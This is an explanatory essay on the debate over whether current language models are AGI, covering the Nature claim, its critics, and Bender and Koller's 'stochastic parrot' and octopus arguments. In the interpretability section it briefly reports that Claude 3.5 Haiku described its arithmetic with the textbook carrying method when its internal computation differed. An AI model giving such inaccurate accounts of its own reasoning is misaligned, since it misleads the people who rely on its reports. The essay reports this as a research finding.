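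The third step begins from what they call a common informal definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". This could mean almost all the tasks that any human can do, from proving theorems to writing novels, or only those that one particular human can do. Chen means the second, which is a much easier standard, since he told Johnson that models are generally intelligent insofar as individual humans are. This reading also helps the argument deal with memory, where Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for long-term storage. David Duffy, a commenter at Daily Nous, compared such gaps to the effects of brain disorders like Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory without making a person unintelligent. The comparison is fair for one gap at a time, but it is less clear that we would call a person with all the gaps at once intelligent, and a patient with memory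 loss has usually had decades of ordinary learning first.

The claim that general intelligence need not be perfect led to a dispute over hallucination, the usual term for a model confidently making things up. Chen and his colleagues point out that people have false memories and often assert them confidently. The philosopher Elisa Freschi replied that using the same vocabulary for both obscures a difference, because a model picks the wrong statistical association and so makes mistakes no person would make. Another commenter thought that a philosophy professor could tell you roughly where their own answers were unreliable, while a model's errors are unpredictable.

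Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a reply in Nature and a longer version titled *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. The longer version cites an experiment in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions, and often gave the same final ratings. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when the uncertainty was flagged in the prompt. This is good evidence against those models being AGI, because knowing when to doubt oneself matters in almost every kind of work. It would not apply to later models that learned to express doubt when it is warranted.

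### What the claimants could cite in 2026

Chen and his colleagues described three tiers of evidence, each more demanding than the last. The first covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few humans ever make. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and argued that the third cannot be necessary, since we don't demand it of people.

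In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had far less to work with:

| Evidence | Noema, 2023 | Nature, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Fluency, which they warned against trusting | Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of Turing tests |
| Hard problems | Passes in professional exams, which they also distrusted | Gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problems |
| Open mathematical problems | None | Correct solutions to some |
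| Arithmetic | "Simple arithmetic mistakes", which they admitted | No longer a serious objection |

The two arguments differ in logic as well as strength. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had to persuade readers that breadth mattered more than performance, because the models often performed poorly. The Nature argument rests on both breadth and performance. A reader could consistently reject the first argument and accept the second, because the models had changed. Some readers thought the second argument was late. In a Leiter Reports blog discussion of the Nature piece, *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote that the claim had been true for more than two years, which would date it to the models of 2023.

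Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that success on tests is not the same as flexibility. Tests isolate particular skills and leave out the complications of real situations, and developers increasingly train on the tests themselves or on data that closely resembles them. They cite medical studies in which models kept answering accurately after researchers removed important information from the questions, but gave unstable answers when the questions changed slightly. A model that doesn't need the information is presumably using some shortcut. The objection is stronger against old, fixed exams than against olympiads, which set new problems every year.

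Melanie Mitchell gives a better reason to doubt the tiers. Her Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence* argues that having one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. Someone who solves PhD-level physics problems can almost certainly count a small stack of blocks, but the models in the BabyVision test were very bad at this only a month before the Nature piece appeared. A model can therefore reach the second tier and still fail tasks that seem to belong below the first. Chen and his colleagues could reply that the failures were mainly visual, but they would need a similar reply for every such gap, and a long list of exceptions would make the human comparison less convincing. Mitchell's objection would no longer apply if later models closed the gaps.

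The critics also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. They think general intelligence should have a larger effect. The estimate is weak evidence because it is a forecast and firms can take years to reorganise around a new technology. Under Morris and colleagues' principles, a system can also count as AGI before anyone puts it to work.

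The critics' remarks on mathematics became outdated sooner. Models had solved a few problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The three critics replied that the models had mostly searched through and recombined existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open only because few people cared about them. A paper quoted by one Leiter Reports commenter largely supported this view, concluding that the right expert could easily have solved the problems it covered. AI has since proved much deeper results, so nobody can now dismiss its mathematics as solutions to obscure problems.

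### Whether the same behaviour means the same thing

The fifth step says that we should infer intelligence from behaviour in machines as we do in people. When we see someone solve problems and hold conversations, we conclude that they are intelligent because that best explains what they do. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, agrees that we reason this way about people but denies that the same reasoning applies to machines, since he counts how a thing was made as part of the evidence.

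Maudlin uses fruit as an example. In a grocery shop, a quick look is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. That would change if you learned that many people had spent a lot of time making imitation fruit, and that some of it might be on the shelf. Checking more closely would not mean you were biased against the apples. Similarly, Maudlin thinks we are right to judge a chatbot by a different standard once we know that engineers built it to produce humanlike text.

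Probability theory shows why this is reasonable. Let I mean that a system is intelligent and B mean that it behaves in a certain impressive way. Then

$$\frac{P(I \mid B)}{P(\text{not } I \mid B)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not } I)} \times \frac{P(B \mid I)}{P(B \mid \text{not } I)}$$

In a hypothetical example, an intelligent system would give a certain good answer 90% of the time, and an unintelligent one would give it by chance once in 1,000 tries. Getting that answer would then multiply the odds that the system is intelligent by 900. But if engineers had trained an unintelligent system to give the answer 60% of the time, the same answer would multiply the odds by only 1.5.

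Under the formula, behaviour could settle the matter, since some behaviour, such as solving new and difficult problems, may be very unlikely from a mere imitator. But when a reader asked Maudlin whether good enough results alone could ever convince him, he said of course not, because an enormous table of stored answers could produce the same results without any intelligence. No future test score will therefore overcome his objection.

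Evidence other than a model's answers might change Maudlin's mind. He says that we call others intelligent when we have reason to think that they are doing something "appropriately similar" to what we do. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* uses three levels from the neuroscientist David Marr that help make this more precise. Two systems can be alike in the problem they solve, in the representations and steps they use to solve it, or in their physical material. Maudlin would find the inference to intelligence much more plausible for a silicon-based alien that had evolved, so he can't be demanding the same material. He presumably cares about the steps, which researchers can study by looking inside a model. If they found that a model reasoned in a humanlike way, he would have a reason to change his mind.

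Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter in Nature, extends the point about origins. Vannacci argues that intelligence has no competing explanation in people, because we do not fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour. Language models' behaviour does have a competing explanation, because we know that they work by predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks that AGI is possible, but that proving it would require behaviour that a system's known mechanism cannot fully explain.

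No machine could meet this criterion, because everything a computer does results from its mechanism. Engineers would look for a fault if something seemed to have another cause. Vannacci's reasoning would also seem to leave no need to call humans intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. Knowing that developers trained a model to predict tokens does not explain how it solves a particular problem, any more than knowing about natural selection explains how people do algebra. As Bergen told Johnson, researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

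Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that the inference is circular. Developers train models to produce language that looks thoughtful, so that language can't serve as independent evidence of thought. This is persuasive about conversation, where looking right is a large part of what the training rewards. But Salvaggio makes an exception for programming. Code either runs or it doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell apart from one that can, and much the same is true of valid proofs. His exception therefore covers a good part of the second tier, although it leaves open whether a machine that can code and prove theorems is thinking.

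Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the broadest version of the objection, that similar behaviour gives no insight into what produces it. They recall an experiment from 1964 in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly. However, researchers would discover what the pigeons could not do by testing their behaviour further, and the critics' own evidence about news sources also came from comparing behaviour. Their examples support the view that one kind of behaviour is not enough, which Chen and his colleagues accept, but they don't show that behaviour is uninformative.

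### Bodies

Chen and his colleagues reject several other requirements for general intelligence, including a body. They think people who demand a body hold AI to a standard they apply to nothing else. We would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and we would say the same of a brain in a vat. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Chen and his colleagues also reply to the charge that models are stochastic parrots.

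Daniel Story found a tension between this answer and the informal definition the argument starts from, which measures a system against the cognitive tasks that humans do. Some of those tasks involve movement or contact with the physical world. Chen and his colleagues call it bias towards humans when critics mention these tasks, but their own definition uses humans as the measure. Story wrote at Daily Nous that the alien on the radio might be very intelligent and still not be an AGI by that definition.

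The argument could be repaired by limiting it explicitly to tasks that need no body, as Morris and colleagues did in "Levels of AGI", but the claim would then be narrower. A model that could do everything a person does at a desk would qualify, and readers would need to remember that the test never covered nursing or plumbing. Story's point about consistency holds however good the models are, but it would no longer matter if a model could also control a robot as well as people control their bodies.

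Will Conner thought the answer missed the main reason for wanting a body. Critics usually ask for one because they think general intelligence involves responding to feedback from one's surroundings. Hawking received such feedback all his life, and he moved around like anyone else in his childhood and youth. His case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but not that it can develop without any contact with the world. The best evidence on whether it can develop that way is what the models themselves can do.

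The legal philosopher Brian Leiter gave an example of what might be missing. Law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges cite statutes and precedents in their opinions, but sometimes decide for reasons they leave out, such as economic policy or political preference, so those reasons are missing from the text a model learns from. One reader of Leiter Reports replied that this made the models ignorant, not unintelligent, and a law student isn't stupid for lacking a judge's experience. Another reader suggested that developers could train models with other kinds of feedback, such as simulated cases, instead of relying only on published opinions. Leiter's example therefore shows a real limit of learning from text, though later models may not share it.

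### Goals of one's own

The same authors also deny that intelligence requires agency. They admit that models do not set independent goals, and that even coding agents usually act only when a user gives them a task. They compare such a model to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers but speaks only when asked. They argue that this oracle would still be intelligent.

Conner was surprised at how brief this was. Many people think that a general intelligence must form new goals when its situation changes, and the oracle simply assumes that they are wrong. An anonymous contributor to Leiter Reports gave the fuller argument:

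- We call behaviour intelligent only in relation to some goal.
- If the user supplies the goal, as with a calculator, the intelligence belongs to the user and not to the tool.
- General intelligence must cope with new situations in which nobody has specified a goal.
- A general intelligence must therefore be able to decide for itself what is worth doing.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is also the easiest to question. A user can put a model in an unfamiliar situation and ask it what is worth doing. If it answers well, it has evaluated possible goals, even though the user prompted it to. It still lacks the tendency to begin without a request, but it isn't obvious why that should be part of intelligence. A brilliant engineer who works only on problems that clients bring is no less intelligent than one who starts companies, although the engineer could presumably choose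 to work without a client's request.

Another contributor replied that reasoning models already set subgoals and return to them when an approach fails. That shows that the models can plan towards a goal, but not that they choose a final one. The contributor also called the lack of independent goals a product decision, since companies don't want to sell models with unpredictable aims, and pointed to experimental agents that generate their own goals. If that is right, developers could answer the objection by building a different kind of system, though many of them would consider it unsafe. The objection would still apply to the models that Chen and his colleagues called AGI.

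Agency matters more under some definitions than others. OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous" systems, so the oracle would fail that standard however good its answers were. In Legg and Hutter's measure, the environment supplies the reward, so an agent can score well without choosing any goal.

### Learning from less

Children learn words from a few examples, while developers train language models on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Chen and his colleagues reply that slow learning need not mean lower intelligence. A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.

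The comparison works for chess but not for generality. If both masters took up an unfamiliar game, the one who learned chess in a year would probably learn it faster, and being good at the next game is much of what people mean by general intelligence. For Chollet, the two masters are equally skilled but the faster learner is more intelligent, at least if they started with the same knowledge. The chess example assumes that intelligence is a level of skill, so it cannot persuade anyone who holds his view.

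Freschi, writing at Daily Nous, thought the difference in data between babies and models was too large to be a matter of degree. She thought the simplest explanation was that a baby recognises a pattern while a model relies on sheer quantity. A reader of Leiter Reports objected to comparing models with people while ignoring the computing power and energy the models use, and likened it to firing a projectile from an enormous cannon and announcing that one has achieved bird flight.

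A defender can give a better answer than the example of the chess masters. Training produces the model, and in-context learning is how it handles something new afterwards. If we compare training with evolution and childhood together, the fair test is how many examples the trained model needs to learn a new task. When the grid puzzles were presented as text, o3 matched people's accuracy after only a few examples, though it used unintended rules more often than they did. On this view, the strength of the objection depends on how well models perform on such tests. A model may still lose the new skill when the session ends, which this answer doesn't resolve.

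### The charge that claimants lowered the bar

Marcus and Davis called the Noema essay an "epic act of goal-post shifting". They compared it with a definition that Marcus had worked out for a proposed bet with Elon Musk, after consulting Goertzel and Shane Legg. The definition requires a flexible, general system whose "resourcefulness and reliability" at least roughly match a human's. Marcus later dated the definition to May 2023, but his posts from that autumn place it about 18 months earlier, so it must date from 2022. Marcus and Davis reported that when they asked Legg about the essay, he agreed that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had lowered the standard for AGI.

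The essay used a lower standard than this definition, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig treated reliability as something to improve later. But they had not written the definition, and Marcus and Davis quote no earlier statement in which either of them accepted it. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus says that the meaning of AGI has been reasonably clear for a long time, so anyone who uses a different one has changed it. The history of the term does not support this, since Gubrud used it for military systems, Wang and Goertzel for capable learners, and OpenAI for autonomous workers. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig chose an easy definition after the machines existed, which is a good reason for suspicion, but nobody has shown that they had previously accepted a harder one.

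In 2023 Legg defined AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, and said it was not far off. Marcus (2023), in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, called this a subtle redefinition, because Legg had approved of the earlier wording about reliability. Unlike most accusations of moving the goalposts, this one is based on two dated positions from one named person.

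The accusation is still doubtful. A system that beat typical people at virtually every cognitive task would need to be fairly reliable, since tasks like bookkeeping depend mostly on reliability. Marcus argued that a calculator that was merely better than the average human would be useless, and that no proper AGI would get long multiplication wrong. But his own definition requires only reliability comparable to a human's, and humans often get long multiplication wrong, so here he was demanding more than his definition does. Legg had complained that some people wanted a bar so high that most humans would fail, and he was right about Marcus on this point.

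Marcus deserves credit for committing himself to a sufficient criterion. He has written that he will be satisfied if systems meet his definition, "and not until". He may find it harder than he expects to say when a system has met it, because "resourcefulness" has no agreed measure.

The 2026 charge of moving the goalposts concerns the whole field. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant robust competence across many environments, that some people have since redefined it as success on tests or economic usefulness, and that Chen and colleagues rely on such a redefinition. They cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper for the original meaning, which is an odd choice because the measure in that paper sets no threshold for AGI. The measure also counts only the rewards an agent obtains, not how it obtains them, which is hard to reconcile with the critics' complaint that mechanism cannot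 be inferred from behaviour. Wang and Goertzel's older standard, the potential to learn, would have supported their case better, because a model that forgets each session has trouble meeting it.

The critics show that the standard in Nature is easier than the one some founders of the field had in mind, though not that any of the four San Diego researchers who wrote it once held a stricter view. They also show that the four decided how much breadth and depth was enough when they could already see how much the models had. A post from the same month, *AGI is Here*, tries to avoid this problem by using criteria its author would probably have given in 2018, including novel reasoning and planning. That is the right idea, but a memory of what one would have said is much weaker evidence than a written record from the time.

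## The "stochastic parrot" criticism

The best-known phrase in the case against GPT-4V is "stochastic parrot", which describes a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to their meaning. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors coined it in a 2021 paper, and it became a standard reply to anyone who called a chatbot intelligent. In Nature, Chen and colleagues answer that critics scale back the hypothesis after each new success. Checking that charge requires knowing what the critics originally claimed, which was more careful than the slogan.

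### The octopus on the cable

The main argument is a year older than the phrase. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, objected to claims that the language models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, "understood" language. (NLU is short for natural language understanding.) They distinguished form from meaning. Form is the part of language that anyone can observe, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

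$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the purposes people have in speaking. M is a set of pairs, each containing an expression and an intent it can evoke. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the intent to have a window opened. Understanding an expression means working out the intent from it. A model trained only on text is given expressions without intents, so Bender and Koller concluded that it cannot learn which pairs belong to M, however much text it is given.

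They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon, but the octopus cannot help her.

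Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem. One answer was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another was to place the sticks over one's head.

The octopus doesn't know what the words refer to, and it gives useless advice in an unfamiliar situation. Bender and Koller thought that the first problem led to the second, because people constantly have new things to say and a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This step turns a claim about meaning into a prediction about performance. It is the weakest step in the argument, since it assumes that a system must either grasp meaning or memorise answers.

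### A paper mostly about something else

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mostly about the costs and harms of large models. It cites an estimate that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. It also warns that internet text overrepresents the views of privileged groups, and that developers were collecting more of it than anyone could document.

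"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" introduces the parrot while explaining why people find generated text coherent. Readers assume a speaker with beliefs and aims and interpret the words accordingly, as A does with the octopus's messages. But the paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data.

In an October 2024 interview published in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender recalled that she and her co-authors had felt they were on "thin ice" with this passage. In late 2020, most people used language models as parts of larger systems, for instance to choose the most likely of several transcriptions of a recording. In such systems, the information came from the speaker. The passage was a warning about a newer use, in which the model produced the text and readers might think there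 was a person behind it.

Bender also said that the metaphor is better understood as coming from the verb "to parrot" than from the bird, which surely has an inner life. She pointed out that "stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, so a stochastic parrot doesn't have to repeat anything word for word. GPT-4's unicorn drawing is therefore consistent with the phrase as its inventors understood it, even if nobody had ever drawn a unicorn that way.

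People now use the phrase to make two separate claims. The first is that the model does not refer to anything or intend anything. The second is a prediction that the model will fail on problems unlike those in its training data. Either could be true without the other. A pocket calculator intends nothing, yet it correctly multiplies numbers that nobody has multiplied before. A tourist who reads "Where is the station?" from a phrasebook means the question but cannot understand the answer.

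Test results can confirm or refute the prediction, but they bear much less on the claim about meaning, which depends on how a model came to connect its words with the world and on what one thinks meaning requires.

### What pictures change

In 2020, Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two. Someone then shows it a photograph and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. They agreed that this would be a ridiculous test, and their point was that the training never gave the model a chance to learn which words go with which things.

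GPT-4V had the chance to connect words to images, because OpenAI trained it on text and images together. It could find the beers in a photograph of a table and match them to a price on a menu. *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022) had already noted that Bender and Koller allow for meaning in models that ground words in images. In a later version of the thought experiment, Bender asked readers to imagine teaching themselves Thai in the National Library of Thailand. She excluded every illustrated book, which suggests that pictures would make a difference.

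As written, Bender and Koller's 2020 argument does not apply to GPT-4V or, strictly speaking, to the text-only GPT-4. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict text, but OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on people's judgements of its answers. Those judgements carried information that the text alone did not, because whether an answer is true or useful depends on the world.

Bender and Koller acknowledge that even ordinary web text is not quite pure form. They had argued that a model trained only on Java programs could not learn to run one. Colleagues replied that collections of Java code include unit tests, which specify what code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner equipped to recognise these tests would have partial access to meaning.

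None of this shows that GPT-4V means anything by its words. Bender and Koller said only that a model might learn meaning to the extent that the additional data represents what people intend. A sceptic can reply that pictures give a model more data but don't amount to communication. When people talk, each has some idea of what the other knows and is trying to say, but nobody is talking to a model when it processes a photograph and a caption.

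Research on children offers some support for this reply. Bender and Koller cite a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. In an experiment, babies from English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers learned an object's name from an adult who was attending to it with them, but not from one who spoke behind a screen. The television results are the most relevant here because television shows pictures alongside words.

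But GPT-4V did learn from something like television. It never shared attention with anyone, yet it connected words with things well enough to read a receipt. A machine can evidently learn those connections without shared attention, even if children need it.

In their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller distinguish what a speaker intends on a particular occasion from an expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same across uses. They held that a model trained on form alone could learn neither. GPT-4V plausibly learned part of the conventional meaning of "beer" from pictures, namely which things in photographs the word applies to, but this does not show that it intended to tell anyone about beer. For people who think intent is the core of meaning, better vision will never be enough, because a system could describe every photograph perfectly without wanting to inform anybody.

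In the 2024 interview, Bender still described the training data of large language models as "literally sequences of letters", which was out of date for GPT-4V. She also said that people will overestimate a model's link between text and image because they make so much sense of its words. This was a fair warning about GPT-4V, which had turned a Chinese exam question about thirst into a fluent one about units of length.

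### Looking inside the networks

Bender and Koller's prediction assumes that a system without meaning has to memorise. Researchers can check this directly in small networks, where they control the training data and can examine what the network computes.

The most famous experiment uses Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board and turn over their opponent's. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-type network on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4". They gave it neither the board nor the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves. It could have done this by memorising common sequences. To test this, the researchers trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity, and it was right nearly every time.

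A successful probe shows that the information is present, though the network might not use it. To test whether it did, Li's team altered the network's internal activity to represent a board with one disc's colour changed. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. It had built a representation of the board from a record of moves and was using that representation to predict the next move.

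Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out a complete method in an even smaller network. They trained it to add numbers from 0 to 112, starting again from 0 after 112, as a clock does after 12. On this clock, 100 + 20 makes 7. At first the network memorised the sums it had trained on and failed on all others. Much later in training, its errors on new sums quite suddenly fell almost to zero. Nanda's team found that it had learned to treat each number as an angle θ on a circle and to combine the angles with formulas from trigonometry, such as

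$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

No one had given the network this method, which let it add pairs of numbers it had never seen together. A memorised list could not do this. Learning a general procedure is therefore a third possibility, besides grasping a speaker's intent and memorising answers, that the octopus argument left out.

Large commercial models are much harder to study, but in 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model formed a representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced that representation with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model had evidently combined two facts rather than just recalling a sentence.

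Another of their examples supports both sides. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough total along one path, computed the last digit along another, and combined the results. When asked how it had done this, it gave the textbook method of carrying the one. The model had found its own way to add the numbers but more or less parroted the explanation. The researchers also reported that their technique gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

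There is good evidence that networks can predict their data well without learning the laws that produce it. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it was very good at predicting where a planet would go next. They then trained it further to predict the force acting on each planet. This should have been easy if the network had learned Newton's law, which determines both the orbits and the forces. Instead, the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law that changed from one set of simulated solar systems to another.

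An Othello board is easy to discover because the moves determine it completely and a few rules cover everything. Most of the world is more like the coconut, which the telegraph messages barely describe. The experiments refute the general claim that text prediction can only produce memorised patterns. Researchers still have to find out, one piece at a time, how much of the world any particular chatbot represents.

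### New proofs and old shortcuts

The strongest evidence against the prediction comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. Bubeck had named such a proof in 2023 when asked what would be an unambiguous demonstration. In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the shapes of spaces.

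People contributed very different amounts to such results. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the Google DeepMind agents that proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. In another case, computer scientists had spent decades looking for a faster way to find the lowest-weight set of links that connects a network. When Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such a method, they wrote that AI had generated the main ideas entirely, while they had checked, simplified and clarified them.

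A model cannot have copied the solution to an unsolved problem. A sceptic might say that it recombined known techniques, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues said of the easier Erdős problems. That may be true of some of these proofs, and it is true of much human mathematics. But a model that recombines techniques to solve problems experts could not is succeeding on unfamiliar problems, contrary to the prediction that it would fail on them.

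The proofs do not settle the claim about meaning, because Lean accepts or rejects a proof purely by its form and does not understand what a wave or a sphere is. Formal mathematics may be the one field where a system could reach the highest level by manipulating symbols without meaning anything by them. The proofs are also weak evidence of reliability, since a model with access to a checker can make many failed attempts and keep the one that works.

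On reliability, the critics have better evidence. Melanie Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review describes a test in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the small kiwis still count, but a solver that tries to use every number would subtract five. Mitchell writes that all the models the team tested in 2025 did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

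She also gives the example of GPT-4 itself, which did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 but sharply worse on later ones. This fits the prediction. Problems getting harder over the years would not easily explain a sharp drop at the date the training data ended.

These examples fit the ConceptARC results, in which more than a quarter of o3's correct answers to text puzzles came with a rule the designers had not intended. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His opinion carries extra weight because he is not a sceptic. He thinks predicting the next word well requires understanding the world, and that models have developed this understanding.

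Apple's results and Sutskever's remark both predate the models that produced the proofs. Those models may solve the kiwi problem correctly, but the proofs alone don't show whether they do. The claim that models always fail on problems unlike their training data is now false. The weaker claim that their performance drops after changes that would hardly bother a person had good support at least until early 2026.

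### Whether the hypothesis retreats

The clearest recorded prediction is in an appendix to the octopus paper. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 to complete the phrase "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six and ten. They concluded that this problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year, was such a model and could add two-digit numbers after a few examples in the prompt.

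This was a plain failure. Bender and Koller can't easily reply that addition is only a matter of form, because they described arithmetic as an external world into which a system must interpret language. *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender's lecture slides (2026), summarises the octopus argument without changing it and does not return to the arithmetic.

Other claims in the same paper were harder to disprove. Bender and Koller wrote that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test" of conversation. If a system passes, a defender of the claim can always say the test was not sensitive enough.

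Bender and Koller also discussed translation systems that researchers had trained on separate texts in two languages, with no translated sentences to learn from. They admitted that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their thesis. They would then draw the surprising conclusion that accurate translation does not require understanding. It was honest to write this down beforehand, and nobody could accuse them of inventing the excuse later. But it also shows how the thesis can survive any result, because whenever a machine without understanding does a task well, they can conclude that the task did not need understanding.

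The 2021 paper has the same difficulty. Bender and colleagues say that language models succeed only in tasks that a system can approach by manipulating linguistic form, but they do not list those tasks in advance, so a critic can count each new success as one of them. Chen and his colleagues are right about this version of the hypothesis.

Bender's later statements about performance are bolder. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* quotes a talk from November 2024 in which she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared using one to asking a Magic 8 Ball. Taken literally, this cannot be right. The probability of guessing 20 questions correctly, with four options each, is

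$$0.25^{20} \approx 10^{-12}$$

or one in a trillion. She may have meant that nothing in the model aims at truth. That is defensible, but a thermometer doesn't aim at truth either, and nobody would say that it shows the right temperature by chance.

According to WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender also says that these systems do not reason or create. The claim about creating is now wrong if finding a proof that had eluded mathematicians since 1991 counts as creating something. If creating requires intention, however, this repeats the claim about meaning, which no mathematical proof could refute. The slogan can express either claim, which is largely why its opponents find it slippery.

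Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that no system trained only on language would come close to human intelligence, however long its training lasted. Developers have since trained leading models on images and on feedback about their answers, so the success of these models does not contradict the prediction. The prediction also does not help the critics much, because a limit on language-only systems is weak evidence of a limit on systems that have other sources of information.

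Bender's record on the four questions about goalposts is therefore mixed. She and Koller set their criteria in 2020, before any chatbot looked like a candidate for AGI. They never offered a test as sufficient for understanding. They advised researchers to compare models across many tasks, because a system that captures meaning should do well at more than one. But this makes success only an indicator, and they warned in the same passage that a very high score on some tests probably reflects a flaw in the test. Models met the arithmetic criterion as written, and Bender does not seem to have commented on this since.

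Her position has hardly changed since 2020, so she did not move the goalposts, and "retreat" is not quite the right word either. She built her argument for systems trained on text alone and kept applying it after developers had added pictures, human feedback and other training. Her conclusion that the models mean nothing by their output may still be true, but it needs a new argument.

### Where Bender, Hanna and Mitchell stand now

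Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna now reject the question of whether a model is AGI. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) write that the term "famously lacks a precise meaning" and does not refer to any particular technology that is about to appear. They think companies choose definitions to suit their own finances. Their examples include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who said he had no one-sentence definition of AGI. They also argue that promises of AGI help to justify public spending, weaker regulation and neglect of existing social problems.

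Bender has the same objection to the older term "AI". Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that it has been a marketing term since John McCarthy and his colleagues used it in a 1955 grant proposal. It covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech and match photographs of faces, which have little in common. Calling them all "AI" lets the success of one improve the reputation of the others. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) recommends describing each system by what people build or use it to do.

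Hanna and Bender are right that "AGI" is vague, as its many definitions show. But a vague term can still have clear cases. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs make a beard, yet some people definitely have one. We also can't infer what a model can do from its company's motives for using the term. Hanna and Bender call a chatbot proficient at "one thing", predicting words from other words. This is true in the way that a telegraph operator does one thing, though the messages may be about anything.

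This position makes it hard to accuse anyone of moving the goalposts, because if AGI has no definite meaning, there were never any goalposts to move. In October 2023, Bender and Hanna devoted a podcast episode, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, to the Noema essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. The episode notes call the essay's claim "a maze of hype and moving goalposts". Bender and Hanna could answer that the missing definition was their complaint, since it lets speakers put the target wherever they need it. But that is a charge of vagueness, and showing that someone lowered a standard requires saying what the standard was.

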